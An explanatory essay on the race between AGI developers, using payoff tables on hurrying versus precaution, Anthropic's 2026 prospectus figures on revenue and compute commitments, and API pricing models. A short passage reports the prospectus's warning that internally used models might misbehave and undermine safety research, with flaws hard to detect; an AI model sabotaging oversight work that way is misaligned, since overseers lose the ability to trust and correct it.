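# Competitive advantage from AGI and the race between its developers

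## How an expected advantage becomes a race

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people at most or all cognitive work. Companies define it differently. OpenAI's definition, quoted in the advocacy essay *Keep the Future Human*, is "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work." Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, said in ChinaTalk's interview *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition* that all the companies are trying to build a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", something like ten million polymaths of Nobel Prize standard.

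Only a few companies, known as frontier developers, can train models at or near the highest capability available. In that interview, which he gave after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, Amodei listed Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, perhaps Meta and xAI, and now maybe DeepSeek. Frontier developers sell chatbot subscriptions to the public. They also sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software use a model that stays on the developer's computers. API customers usually pay by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word or part of one. Some developers, including DeepSeek, instead publish a model's trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run it. A developer that releases one of these open-weight models gives up most of its control over who uses it.

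Companies in every industry compete, but the worry about AGI is that developers expect a large reward for reaching it first, while careless work could seriously harm everyone. Some developers share this worry. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, listed loss of control over AI systems, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption among the risks, and wrote that a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" can make them worse.

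### What a developer hopes to gain

A developer that reaches AGI first might gain in several ways. It could charge higher prices, because customers who need the best model would have no alternative until a rival caught up. It could also control access, refusing the model to competitors or keeping the best version for its own use. *Keep the Future Human* says that a large part of what companies are after is "the power to control who gets access".

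The leading developer could also speed up its research by having its models do part of the work of building the next ones. Anthropic's model Claude already writes more than 80% of the code the company merges into its systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If models came to build better models that then did the same, a process called recursive self-improvement, a small head start might grow with each round.

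The final gain is lasting economic or political power. A developer whose models could replace workers outright might take a share of the world's wage bill, and *Keep the Future Human* estimates that even a modest fraction would be worth trillions of dollars a year. A developer far enough ahead might also use its models against its competitors. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) asks readers to imagine a company that suddenly has tools for cyber offence and defence more than a decade ahead of everyone else's.

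The gain from higher prices would last only until a rival catches up, but faster research, if it compounds, could stop the rival from ever catching up. This is why people who expect recursive self-improvement value being first so highly.

### The argument in steps

Askell and her two co-authors worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper. Their argument follows, with the gains described above added.

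1. A developer expects a prize, meaning extra value from reaching AGI first rather than later.
2. The prize shrinks or vanishes for whoever comes second.
3. Speed raises the chance of coming first.
4. Precautions cost speed. Testing, security, delay, and alignment work (getting a model to behave as people intend) use up time, staff and computing power that could have gone into capability.
5. Part of the harm from skipping precautions falls on other people.
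6. So each developer takes fewer precautions than all of them would prefer.

The argument works only if precautions make a real difference. Amodei (2026) is emphatic that they do, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether someone can use a model to build a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers install and how they test them.

A race can start if coming first is worth more than coming second, even if the winner does not take everything and nobody is greedy or reckless. When one company cuts its spending on safety to go faster, its expected place improves and everyone else's gets worse, which gives the others a reason to cut too. In the extreme, Askell and colleagues write, companies could keep cutting until winning is barely worth anything to the winner. They mostly treat companies as if they cared only about profit, but they call this a kind of worst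 case, say they do not find it plausible, and warn that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling.

### Two developers who would rather be careful

Suppose that two equally good developers, A and B, can each be careful or hurry, and that coming first is worth 12 to either of them and coming second is worth nothing. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning, but if only one hurries, it is certain to win. Hurrying also creates a risk of a disaster that would harm both developers and the public. The risk from one developer hurrying lowers the expected payoffs of A and B by 4 each.

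| | B is careful | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets −4, B gets 8 |
| A hurries | A gets 8, B gets −4 | A gets −2, B gets −2 |

If both developers are careful, each has a 50% chance of winning 12, for an expected value of 6. If only A hurries, A wins 12 and B wins nothing, but both lose 4 to the hazard A creates. If both hurry, each again has a 50% chance of winning 12, but each loses 8 because there are now two hazards.

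If B is careful, A gets 8 by hurrying and 6 by being careful. If B hurries, A gets −2 by hurrying and −4 by being careful. Whatever B does, A does better by 2 if it hurries, and B can reason in the same way. So both hurry and get −2 each, when they could have had 6 each by being careful, and neither gains a lead over the other. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither developer's payoff includes the additional harm to the public.

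If the prize is 6 instead of 12 and nothing else changes, two careful developers get 3 each. A developer that hurries alone gets 6 minus 4, or 2, and its careful rival still gets −4. If both hurry, each gets −5. Each developer is now better off by 1 if it is careful, whatever the other does, so neither hurries.

The general rule is short. In this example hurrying always adds half a chance of winning. Write F for the value of coming first, S for the value of coming second, and h for the part of the harm that a hurrying developer brings on itself. A developer then hurries when

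(F − S) / 2 > h.

With a prize of 12, the left side is 6, which is more than 4, but with a prize of 6 it is only 3. The "half" comes from assuming that the developers are level and that speed decides who wins. A developer with a big lead has less to gain from hurrying, although formal models of races differ on how a lead affects safety overall.

Trust plays no part so far, because hurrying pays (or fails to pay) whatever the rival does. A small change brings it in. Put the prize back to 12, and suppose that courts would make a hurrying developer pay damages of 3, but only if a careful rival had shown that the precautions were practicable. A developer that hurries alone now gets 5, which is less than the 6 it would get if both were careful. Against a rival that hurries, though, hurrying is still the better choice. If p is the probability that A gives to B's being careful, A should be careful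 when

6p − 4(1 − p) > 5p − 2(1 − p),

that is, when p is above two thirds. So two developers who would both happily be careful will both hurry if each puts the chance of the other's being careful at 60%.

Askell and colleagues use this inequality, with letters in place of numbers, to identify five factors that make cooperation on safety more likely: more trust between developers, a larger gain when everyone is careful, a smaller loss from being careful alone, a smaller gain from hurrying alone, and a worse result when everyone hurries. They admit that the model is crude, because care comes in degrees, a company can neglect safety without ever deciding to, and it may be hard to tell from outside whether a rival is keeping its word. They also think that modeling a single round makes the outlook too gloomy, since companies that interact repeatedly can reward care and punish haste.

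### A mistaken belief works just as well

All the payoffs above are expectations. A developer acts on what it believes the prize is worth and what it believes its rivals will do. Suppose the prize is worth 6 but both developers think it is worth 12. Both hurry and get −5 each, whereas with a correct estimate they would have got 3 each. They also do worse than the −2 each would get by hurrying if the prize really were worth 12, because the hazard is the same but the prize is smaller.

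Two questions therefore need separate evidence: whether leads in AI have benefited the developers who held them, and whether developers act as if a lead will benefit them. Evidence that past leads brought no benefit would make people safer only if developers believed it. For this reason, Askell and colleagues include correcting false beliefs among their remedies.

Rivals' progress does seem to make developers hurry. In December 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly declared an internal "code red" to improve ChatGPT after Google's newest Gemini model beat it on benchmarks, according to Observer's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Sounds Alarm on A.I. Firms' 'YOLO' Spending* (2025). Amodei said that Anthropic, which sells mainly to businesses, did not have to declare any code reds. The episode is evidence that OpenAI hurried, but not that anyone there dropped a precaution. Amodei's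 remark suggests that companies in different parts of the market may not see themselves as competing for quite the same prize.

### Leads in time and leads in capability

A developer's lead can be measured in time, as how long the second developer will need to reach the leader's current level, or in capability, as how much better the leader's model is now. For the same lead in time, faster progress means a larger lead in capability. If both developers gain 2 points a month on some test and one is three months behind, the gap is 6 points. If both speed up to 4 points a month and the lag is still three months, the gap is 12 points.

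Customers compare the models currently available, so a developer's power to charge more depends mainly on how much more capable its model is. Precautions take time, so a developer considering a delay will weigh it against how many months ahead it is. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei called a six-week delay to Anthropic's next model "very substantial" because the American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay is about half of a three-month lead.

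If recursive self-improvement keeps accelerating AI progress, a constant three-month lead will mean a larger and larger gap in capability. A developer may then be unwilling to accept a delay of a few weeks that would have made little difference a few years earlier.

### Where the argument could fail

The advantage of developing AGI first may be small. Business researchers have argued for decades about whether entering a market first makes a company do better. *First Movers Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1988) identified three sources of advantage: leadership in technology, early control of scarce assets, and the cost to buyers of switching to a later brand. Marvin Lieberman's encyclopedia entry *First mover advantage* added network effects, which make a product more attractive as more people use it. He thought that a first mover cannot keep its advantage without at least one of the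 four, and that technological leadership is hard to hold where progress is rapid, since rivals get more chances to overtake the leader.

Market pioneers have a poor record. UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* surveys the research. Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis found in 1993 that nearly half of market pioneers had failed, and that earlier researchers had missed many of the failures and counted surviving followers as pioneers. William Boulding and Markus Christen found in 2003 that being first lowers long-run profits on average. The case most like AI may be European mobile telephony, where the pioneers of second-generation networks lost their advantages in market share and profit when the third generation arrived. Lieberman concludes that "we certainly can't argue being first is better", except in some circumstances.

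New generations of frontier models also arrive quickly. Amodei told ChinaTalk that the cost of a given level of quality falls roughly fourfold a year, and that several companies would soon make models as good as DeepSeek's very cheaply. By ordinary business standards, a lead in AI therefore looks like a weak asset. The main reply is that no pioneer in these studies sold a product that could do its maker's research. The case for a large prize rests mostly on the possibility that AI could do this and on the power that might follow, and business history offers little evidence about either. Askell and colleagues call the idea of a definite finishing line speculative. They limit their argument to cases with at least a moderate first-mover advantage, and add that companies may instead face a perpetual race to stay ahead, in which the pressure to hurry would remain.

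A shared prize has the same effect as a small one. If coming first in the example were worth 12 and coming second 8, a developer that hurried would gain only 2 and cause itself 4 of harm.

Customers might also pay for precautions. An extra 3 for any careful developer would reverse the choice in the table, where hurrying is better by only 2. But buyers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is. Amodei sees some pressure of this kind in hiring. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take much more interest in it. He says customers sometimes have a similar effect. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but doubts that the tradeoff is worthwhile. He argues that Anthropic has to race to set the example, which induces others to race as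 well.

Finally, the harm might fall mainly on the careless developer. In the table, a developer that hurries does 8 of damage to the pair and bears 4 of it. If it had to bear all 8, it would no longer gain by hurrying, although the total harm would be the same. Askell and colleagues think this is the most likely reason why drug companies, which also want to be first, do not race to the bottom on safety, since regulators, courts and customers penalize them for failures. Such penalties do not always work. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* gives the example of Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus, and people died as a result. The size of possible AI disasters is a further problem, because a company cannot pay out more than it has. Once a possible disaster is large enough to bankrupt it, the threat of damages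 gives it no extra reason to guard against a larger one.

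## Anthropic's 2026 prospectus: what a developer expects from staying ahead

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement, called Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The main part of this statement is the prospectus, which investors read before they buy. Anthropic published its filing on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 2 and 10 November. In the 10 November version, it offered shares at $70 to $78 each, which would value the company at up to $1.02 trillion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

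Anthropic wrote the prospectus to sell shares and to protect itself from lawsuits, and both purposes affect its value as evidence. The passages on growth present the company's prospects favorably. Anthropic included the warnings because shareholders who lose money will find it harder to sue over a risk that the company disclosed. Jay Ritter, who studies stock-market listings at the University of Florida, pointed out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a long list of risks. So when Anthropic warns that something could happen, readers learn little about how likely the company thinks it is. The revenue figures and contracts are better evidence, although the third-quarter accounts are unaudited and Anthropic cautions on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that the information is incomplete and may change.

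### Revenue from the newest models

Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025 and $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. It reported a net loss of $104 billion for those nine months, but about $94.3 billion of that is an accounting charge caused by the rise in its own valuation. Usage-based sales made up 79% of the nine-month revenue, and five customers supplied about a quarter of the total. Muppidi and Hirsch point out in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* that many customers have no long-term contract and can cut their spending at any time.

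Anthropic therefore has to keep winning the same customers. In a draft of the prospectus, it told investors that new models increase usage and so revenue. It said that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases was "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development", according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*.

TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue "last quarter" came from models less than six months old. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* gives the same figure, but the two articles share so much material that they probably draw on the same report. Neither names the quarter. The full accounts in the October filing end on 30 June, but the filing also includes some statistics for July to September, so the figure could be for the quarter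 ending in June or the one after it.

The share of revenue from models under six months old measures how fast customers move to newer models. If a developer releases a model every three months and all its customers switch within days, nearly all its revenue will come from models under six months old, even if no release ever brings in a new customer. To know what a six-month pause would cost, one would also need to know how many customers would stay with the old model and how many would leave for OpenAI or Google.

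The third quarter of 2026 is a rough test of what happens when a developer's models slip relative to its rivals'. Mowshowitz thinks this happened to Anthropic when people disliked several versions of Opus, one of its main model lines, and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. Anthropic's revenue still rose 47%, from $11.6 billion to $17.0 billion, but it had risen 144% in the previous quarter. If he is right, the slip slowed Anthropic's growth but did not reduce its revenue.

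The slowdown has other possible explanations. Growth of 144% a quarter was very unlikely to last. Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026) adds that large customers such as Meta and Microsoft had been pushing their staff toward in-house tools, that many companies had begun to limit spending on AI, and that daily use of Codex, OpenAI's rival coding product, had risen tenfold since early August.

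On 22 September Anthropic released Opus 5.5, which Mowshowitz considers clearly the best model available. By the end of October its annualized revenue was about $81 billion, up $10 billion in a month, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Nvidia, Microsoft i Google stawiają na Anthropica. Nadchodzi gigantyczny debiut na giełdzie*. That 14% monthly growth would compound to about 48% over three months, almost exactly the third-quarter pace. One month is too short to be conclusive, but revenue growth did not obviously speed up after Anthropic regained the best model.

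### Rivals who are also suppliers

Anthropic names Google and OpenAI as its main competitors among frontier developers, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). Google also owns shares in Anthropic, supplies it with computing power and resells its models. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) reports that 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces of companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Anthropic warns that these companies could favor their own models in pricing, placement or access to computing power.

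The prospectus also warns that "the degree of differentiation among advanced AI models may narrow". TechCentral.ie cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open-weight models trail closed ones by only about four months on average. If Anthropic's models became hard to tell apart from cheaper ones, the company would have little else to sell, because nearly all its revenue comes from AI. Google and Meta, by contrast, also earn revenue from advertising.

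### How much compute Anthropic has agreed to buy

Anthropic needs a great deal of compute to stay at the frontier, and must reserve much of it years ahead. News reports have put its commitments at between $417 billion and $900 billion. The figures differ mainly because they cover different things.

| Figure | Reported by | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| At least $417 billion | TechCentral.ie, Yeni Şafak | Rent for chips and servers agreed since late 2025 that Anthropic owes whatever the state of its business |
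| About $450 billion | The Wall Street Journal, from a draft prospectus | Cloud computing agreements over seven to ten years, most of them noncancelable |
| Up to $807 billion | The New York Times | All the contracts in the October prospectus at their maximum, including cancelable and conditional ones |
| $895.4 billion | Anthropic, 2 November | Purchase commitments and leases, including some that it signed after 30 September |
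| $900.9 billion | Anthropic, 10 November | The updated total of purchase commitments and leases |

The two lowest figures are both close to the amount that Anthropic cannot avoid paying. Mowshowitz quotes the Journal's breakdown of the $450 billion: $111 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon, $31 billion to Microsoft, up to $86 billion to the smaller cloud companies Nscale and Lambda, and the rest to others.

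The Times's tally is nearly double the $417 billion because it adds contracts that Anthropic may never have to pay in full. The largest is a deal with Elon Musk's SpaceX. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) quotes Anthropic as agreeing to spend up to $120.5 billion under this deal. It runs into 2029, but Anthropic can leave from 2027 with 90 days' notice. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) explains that the final cost of other contracts depends on conditions such as how much capacity the supplier delivers.

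Anthropic's own total is higher still. Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic's commitment to Google alone rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion between the October filing and the first amendment. The larger total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects it might pay under arrangements with no fixed dollar amount, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026). Only about $320 billion of the $895.4 billion appears in the prospectus's standard table of contractual obligations.

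The payments are also spread over many years, some as late as 2045. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of the $900.9 billion before the end of 2030, according to dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Sets IPO Price Range At $70-$78 Per Share; Launches Roadshow* (2026). The similarity to the Journal's $450 billion is a coincidence.

### Why fixed bills make it worse to fall behind

Of the $900.9 billion, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027. That is slightly more than the $67.8 billion Anthropic would take in over a year at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic can pay, since it had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026 and its revenue is still growing. Another $381 billion falls due from October 2027 to the end of 2030, or about $117 billion a year. Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic 58% of its revenue in the third quarter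 of 2026. At that share, spending $117 billion a year would require about $200 billion in annual revenue, roughly two and a half times Anthropic's annualized revenue in October 2026. The comparison is rough, because some of the money will buy equipment whose cost Anthropic can spread over several years.

Anthropic could reduce this risk by renting compute at short notice, but that is expensive. It spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter, at prices well above those in its multi-year contracts. Rijo reports that Anthropic gives this spending as a main reason for its $567 million operating loss. A developer therefore has to choose between cheaper compute that it must pay for even if it doesn't need it and more expensive compute that it can give up.

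A simple example shows how long contracts affect the incentive to race. Suppose a developer earns $100 billion a year while it leads, and spends $60 billion on compute and $30 billion on everything else, leaving a profit of $10 billion. If it falls behind, it loses 30% of its revenue.

If the developer can give up some of its compute, its compute bill also falls by 30%, to $42 billion. It then takes in $70 billion and spends $72 billion, for a loss of $2 billion, which is $12 billion worse than if it had stayed ahead. If it must pay for all the compute anyway, it spends $90 billion on the same revenue and loses $20 billion, which is $30 billion worse.

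By the rule in the previous section, a developer with one equal rival hurries if half the difference between first and second place exceeds the harm that hurrying would cause it. Half the difference is $6 billion with flexible compute and $15 billion with fixed contracts. If hurrying would cause the developer $10 billion of harm, it will be careful with flexible compute and hurry with fixed contracts, even though the technology and the danger are the same.

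The example exaggerates the effect if the developer can resell spare compute or use it for research. But it leaves out the possibility of default, which lenders and suppliers would consider well before the money ran out.

### The fear of investing too little

Well before it had much revenue, Anthropic was telling investors that a lead would be decisive. In a pitch deck that TechCrunch obtained in 2023, it predicted that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". This has not happened so far. TechCentral.ie observes that none of the paid models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has stayed in the lead for long. However, the prediction was about later generations of models, which have only begun to appear.

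Other companies' leaders have said that spending too little is a greater risk than spending too much. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told analysts in July 2024 that the risk of under-investing was "dramatically greater", and that Alphabet could find other uses for surplus infrastructure. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he saw more risk in being too slow. Two months later Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI was more likely to suffer from having too little computing power than too much.

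All three men were defending large spending plans, so they had reason to stress the danger of spending too little. Pichai's argument is also much stronger for Alphabet than for Anthropic, because Alphabet can use spare servers for its search engine and other businesses, while Anthropic has only its AI products.

### Does faster research make a lead grow?

Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that each version of Claude helps to build the next, so the compute it spends on its own use of Claude should speed up its research and end up "further strengthening our leadership position". Rai (2026), in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, reports this passage and the following figures. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026. Each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter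 as in 2024. Anthropic's own use of Claude, valued at the prices it charges customers, grew more than 250-fold between January and September. Since April, the monthly value of that use has exceeded Anthropic's spending on staff, excluding stock-based pay. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as showing that recursive self-improvement is the core of the business plan and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve it.

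Whether a lead grows in this way depends on when the follower gets similar tools. If the leader starts two months ahead and AI tools let it work 1.2 times as fast for a year, it makes progress that would take a follower without the tools 14.4 months. If the follower goes without them all year, it makes 12 months of progress, and the lead grows from 2 months to 4.4.

If the follower gets the same tools two months after the leader, the leader gains an extra 0.4 months of progress before the follower speeds up. The gap in capability then stays at 2.4 months of progress, a fifth larger than at the start. But the follower is now also working 1.2 times as fast, so it needs only 2.4 ÷ 1.2 = 2 months to cover the gap, and the leader's lead in time is the same as at the start.

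| When the follower gets the tools | Gap after a year, in months of ordinary progress | Time the follower needs to close it |
|---|---|---|
| Not during the year | 4.4 | 4.4 months |
| Two months after the leader | 2.4 | 2 months |
| At the same time as the leader | 2 | about 1.7 months |

In general, if the lead is L months, the tools multiply speed by g and the follower gets them d months late, the follower will end up behind by

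(L + (g − 1)d) / g months.

This is greater than L only if d is greater than L, so the lead in time grows only if the follower waits longer for the tools than it was already behind. Recursive self-improvement alone does not change this. If the tools keep getting better and the follower gets each improvement two months late, it will remain two months behind, although the gap in capability will keep growing. A follower that has to build its own tools with less compute or less skilled staff could also fall further behind in time.

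The size of the speedup is uncertain too. Writing code is only one part of research, so a 45-fold increase in code does not mean 45 times as much progress. If coding takes up a fifth of the time needed for a research result, and AI makes it 45 times as fast while the other work takes as long as before, research goes about 1.24 times as fast. If coding takes up half the time, research goes almost twice as fast. In both cases, waiting for experiments to finish, or for enough compute to run them, limits the gain.

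The figure for Anthropic's own use of Claude measures how much Anthropic uses the product and is only weak evidence of how much it benefits. It is still good evidence of what Anthropic expects, because compute is scarce, Anthropic is paying high prices for some of it, and chips used for its own research can't be used to serve customers.

Anthropic also expects a larger effect soon. In the November amendment, it told investors that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Rijo notes that meeting the definition would trigger extra safety rules, so Anthropic has some reason to be careful about announcing it, even if investors might welcome it as a sign of strength.

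The evidence that the lead is compounding is much weaker. Anthropic sells Claude to other AI developers, including Meta and Microsoft, which spent billions of dollars on its technology and so got many of the same coding tools with little delay. OpenAI has its own tool, Codex. This is closest to the case in the table where the leader's advantage in time shrinks. Anthropic's own use of Claude also grew enormously in the same months that, according to Mowshowitz, its models lost ground to its rivals'. This suggests that faster research will widen a developer's lead only if its tools are better than its rivals' or it keeps them to itself. The tools may still have helped Anthropic, since its rivals were also using AI in their research.

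### Safety as a competitive cost

Anthropic also describes faster research as a hazard. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) quotes the company's warning that its models' capabilities may advance faster than its safety work. According to CBS News, Anthropic adds that a flaw in one model could pass into its successors and be "difficult to detect or remediate", and that new models might arrive too quickly to evaluate properly. Claude also does part of the safety research, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes a warning that misbehavior by the models Anthropic uses internally "could undermine that work".

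Anthropic tells prospective investors that its precautions "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors that do not adopt similar constraints". The argument for a race relies on the same claim, that precautions slow a developer down. Anthropic lists this as a risk factor and does not estimate how large the slowdown would be. The draft that Hindustan Times described also contained no figure for safety spending, although Anthropic said separately that safety work took about 6% of the compute for its AI research in a sample week in July. The public filing does mention one concrete example, a training run that was delayed over security concerns.

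Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic plays down both the danger and its own willingness to make sacrifices for safety in order to sound like a normal company. He also reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will let in outside evaluators even if other developers don't, but will not slow frontier development unless the rest of the industry does too. Lucas Wyland Walter, a software entrepreneur interviewed by Observer, thinks caution makes commercial sense because businesses need systems they can trust. He also says that Anthropic "cannot afford to fall too far behind while taking a more cautious approach".

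Ordinary shareholders will have little direct power to make Anthropic move faster. The seven founders will together hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial stake will elect a majority of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' interests alongside its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. These arrangements give Anthropic more freedom than most listed companies to accept a delay. But it must still pay what it owes for compute, and its management says that this requires expanding revenue rapidly.

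## API prices in 2026: how much a lead lets a developer charge

A lead can help a developer pay its compute bills by letting it sell more tokens or charge more for each one. API list prices are public, so outsiders can see fairly directly how much customers will pay for a better model.

### What sets the price of a token

For a developer that sells through an API, training a model costs the same however many customers use it afterwards, while running it to answer requests, which the industry calls inference, costs more with every token. Inference cost sets a floor on the price, because a developer that charges less loses money on each sale, though it may do so for a while to win customers. Once the developer has paid for training, selling at any price above inference cost is better than not selling.

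The nearest rival's price limits what a developer can charge. If two models are equally good and customers can switch easily, either developer can win the other's customers by charging slightly less, and the two may keep cutting until the price is close to inference cost. If one model is better, its developer can charge the rival's price plus whatever the difference in quality is worth to the customer. A developer with no close rival can charge up to the full value of the work.

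Open-weight models push the ceiling down further. Other companies can sell access to one without having to recover what its developer spent on training.

A price cut can therefore mean that inference has become cheaper, that a rival has caught up, or both.

### What happens when models are equal

Competition between equal models can leave developers unable to recover even small fixed costs. Suppose developers A and B have equally good models, and each must spend $10 million on an API, customer support and a team to watch for misuse before it can sell. A sole seller would make $100 million at monopoly prices, or $90 million after the set-up cost. If both sell, the price falls to inference cost and each loses its $10 million.

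| Profit in $ million | B sells | B does not sell |
|---|---|---|
| A sells | A −10, B −10 | A 90, B 0 |
| A does not sell | A 0, B 90 | A 0, B 0 |

Each developer gains $90 million if it is the only seller and loses $10 million if both sell. Both would rather neither sold than both did, but if neither sells, either can gain by starting. Suppose they decide without knowing each other's choice. If there is a 90% chance that B sells, A breaks even on average by selling, since a 10% chance of gaining $90 million offsets a 90% chance of losing $10 million. If each sells with that probability, both end up in the market 81% of the time, and on average neither makes any money.

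The real market is more favorable to developers. A basic API may cost much less to set up, and an early seller can keep customers after others catch up, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. Developers also sell models of different quality at very different prices. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) lists their prices on 17 July for a million tokens of output, the text a model produces.

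| Model | Developer | List price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Meta | $4.25 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | $6 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | $6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | $12 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | $25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | $30 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | $50 |

Customers would not pay nearly twelve times as much for Mythos as for Muse Spark if they thought the two could do the same work.

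### How long a lead takes to repay a training run

In a hypothetical example, a leading developer charges $5 per million tokens, but competition would force the price down to $2.50 if a rival had an equally good model. The leader sells 100 trillion tokens a month, so the extra $2.50 per million tokens brings in $250 million a month. At that rate, it would have to keep its lead for four months to recover the cost of a $1 billion training run.

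This assumes that the leader would sell the same volume at either price, that every customer pays the list price, and that the price falls as soon as the rival catches up. The first assumption matters a great deal. Suppose inference costs $1 per million tokens, so the developer makes $400 million a month at the high price and $150 million at the low one. If charging $5 reduced monthly sales to 60 trillion tokens, the developer would make only $240 million a month while it led. But an equal rival would probably also take some of its customers, and if it took half, the developer would make only $75 million a month without the lead.

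| Assumption about volume | What the lead adds each month | Time to recover $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion tokens at either price | $250 million | 4 months |
| The higher price cuts sales to 60 trillion | $90 million | about 11 months |
| An equal rival would take half the sales | $325 million | about 3 months |

Leads at the frontier are usually shorter than the roughly four months the leader in this example needs to recover the cost of its training run. Epoch AI puts the median tenure at the top of its capabilities index at about seven weeks. If volume stayed constant, a seven-week lead would add about $400 million, or 40% of that cost. Open-weight models lag the frontier by about four months, so the leader would recover its money if they were the only models that could force its price down, but not if the next frontier developer did so after seven weeks.

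The model would still earn something at the lower price for as long as customers kept using it. Vercel, which helps software developers build and run applications, can track this use because its AI Gateway passes customers' requests to models from many AI developers. According to TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*, Vercel found that use of a typical model peaks within four weeks of launch and has a half-life of about six weeks.

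Suppose the example's model sells at full volume during a seven-week lead, and its sales then halve every six weeks. It earns about $640 million above its inference costs during the lead and about $300 million afterwards. The total of about $940 million is slightly less than the $1 billion it cost to train. A developer can extend its lead by releasing a successor before a rival catches up, but it must then pay for another training run.

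### The price of finished work

Customers care about finished work more than tokens. Mahmood, in *Pricing and Competition for Generative AI*, models a customer who keeps trying until the result is satisfactory. If a model costs p per attempt and succeeds with probability V, the customer needs 1/V attempts on average and pays p/V. A rival model that costs q and succeeds with probability W costs q/W. The better model is worth buying as long as

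p ≤ q × V/W.

If the better model succeeds 90% of the time and the cheaper one 50%, the better one can cost up to 1.8 times as much per attempt without costing more per success.

The premium can be much larger if someone has to check each attempt. Suppose that checking costs r, whichever model produced the work. The ceiling becomes

p ≤ (q + r) × V/W − r.

If the cheaper model costs $1 per attempt and an engineer spends $5 worth of time checking each result, the better model can cost up to $5.80 per attempt. At that price, both models cost the customer $12 per finished task, including checking. The same advantage in reliability therefore lets a developer charge nearly six times as much as its rival when expensive people check the work, but less than twice as much when checking is free.

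The cost of a task also depends on how many tokens each attempt uses. PitchBook argues that token prices are a poor guide to that cost, because an AI agent works through a loop of steps and often has to repeat them. OpenAI says in *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) that GPT-5.6 Sol did better than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on an index of coding agents at less than half the cost. Sol's tokens were about half the price of Fable's, so most of that saving may have come from the lower token price.

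Willison (2026), in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, calculated that Anthropic's Opus 4.7 cost about 1.4 times as much as Opus 4.6 after accounting for a new tokenizer, the component that divides text into tokens. If a new tokenizer divides the same text into more tokens, customers pay more even at the same price per token.

Mahmood also finds that the first developer to set a price can end up with no revenue. It keeps some revenue if the second developer earns more by leaving it part of the work. Suppose A charges q, B then sets its price, and customers need equal amounts of coding and translation whatever the price. If B's model is twice as good as A's at coding but half as good at translation, B can charge 2q and win only the coding, or charge q/2 and win both. For each unit of coding and translation, B would earn 2q from the coding alone but only q from both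 together, so it charges 2q and leaves the translation to A.

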